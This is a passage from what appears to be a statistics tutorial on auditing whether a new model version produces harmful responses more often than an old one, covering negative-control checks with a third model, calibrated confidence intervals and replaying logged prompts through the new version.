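A third model's responses are a good way to test for hidden differences between the prompts. The auditor takes the opening messages from both logs, runs them through any third model still available, and applies the same weights as in the main comparison. Suppose this model responds harmfully to 2.0% of the old version's prompts and 2.6% of the new version's. Neither version influenced those responses, so if the gap is larger than chance would produce, the new version's prompts are still riskier after weighting.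 An older model from the same family is probably the most informative choice, because it should fail on similar prompts.

*Negative controls* cautions that a check can fail because of measurement error or selection, and can pass because two biases cancel. It will also pass if the third model refuses almost everything, since that model will show no gap however different the prompts are.

Several such checks can also correct the uncertainty of the main estimate. *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018) compared depression treatments using 52 outcomes that none of them should cause, such as ingrown nails. It used the spread of those false effects to calibrate its confidence intervals, which usually became wider. If a set of placebo comparisons between versions averages near zero but varies by 0.10 points beyond sampling error, the standard error of 0.19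 points in the worked example rises only to 0.21. With ten times as many prompts, the standard error would rise from 0.06 to 0.12, because a larger log reduces the sampling error but not the hidden bias.

### Replaying part of the log

If the new version still runs, the auditor can test the adjustment directly by replaying the old version's prompts through it. The replay must use the same system prompt and filters as the original service. Based on the new version's log in the opening table, the auditor would expect harmful responses to 4% of the old version's 1,000 risky prompts. A replay rate of 6% would mean that the old version had received more dangerous prompts than the covariates showed, so the weighted comparison had made the old version look worse than it was. A gap of less than about 1.4 points could be chance.

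Where replay is possible, its result should replace the weighted estimate. If privacy rules allow the auditor to replay only some conversations, comparing the replayed and weighted results for those conversations still helps the auditor judge how far to trust the weights on the rest. The replayed conversations should be a random sample, because users who agree to share their data may send safer prompts.

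Jin and Syrgkanis prove that replaying the models, together with a small randomised experiment, is enough to estimate each model's value for single exchanges. The biased log can improve precision, but the comparison is valid without it. They need the experiment because users' ratings depend partly on who is rating. Scores from a fixed grader that sees only the prompt and response don't depend on the user, so replaying both versions on the same prompts is enough to compare harmful output in single exchanges.
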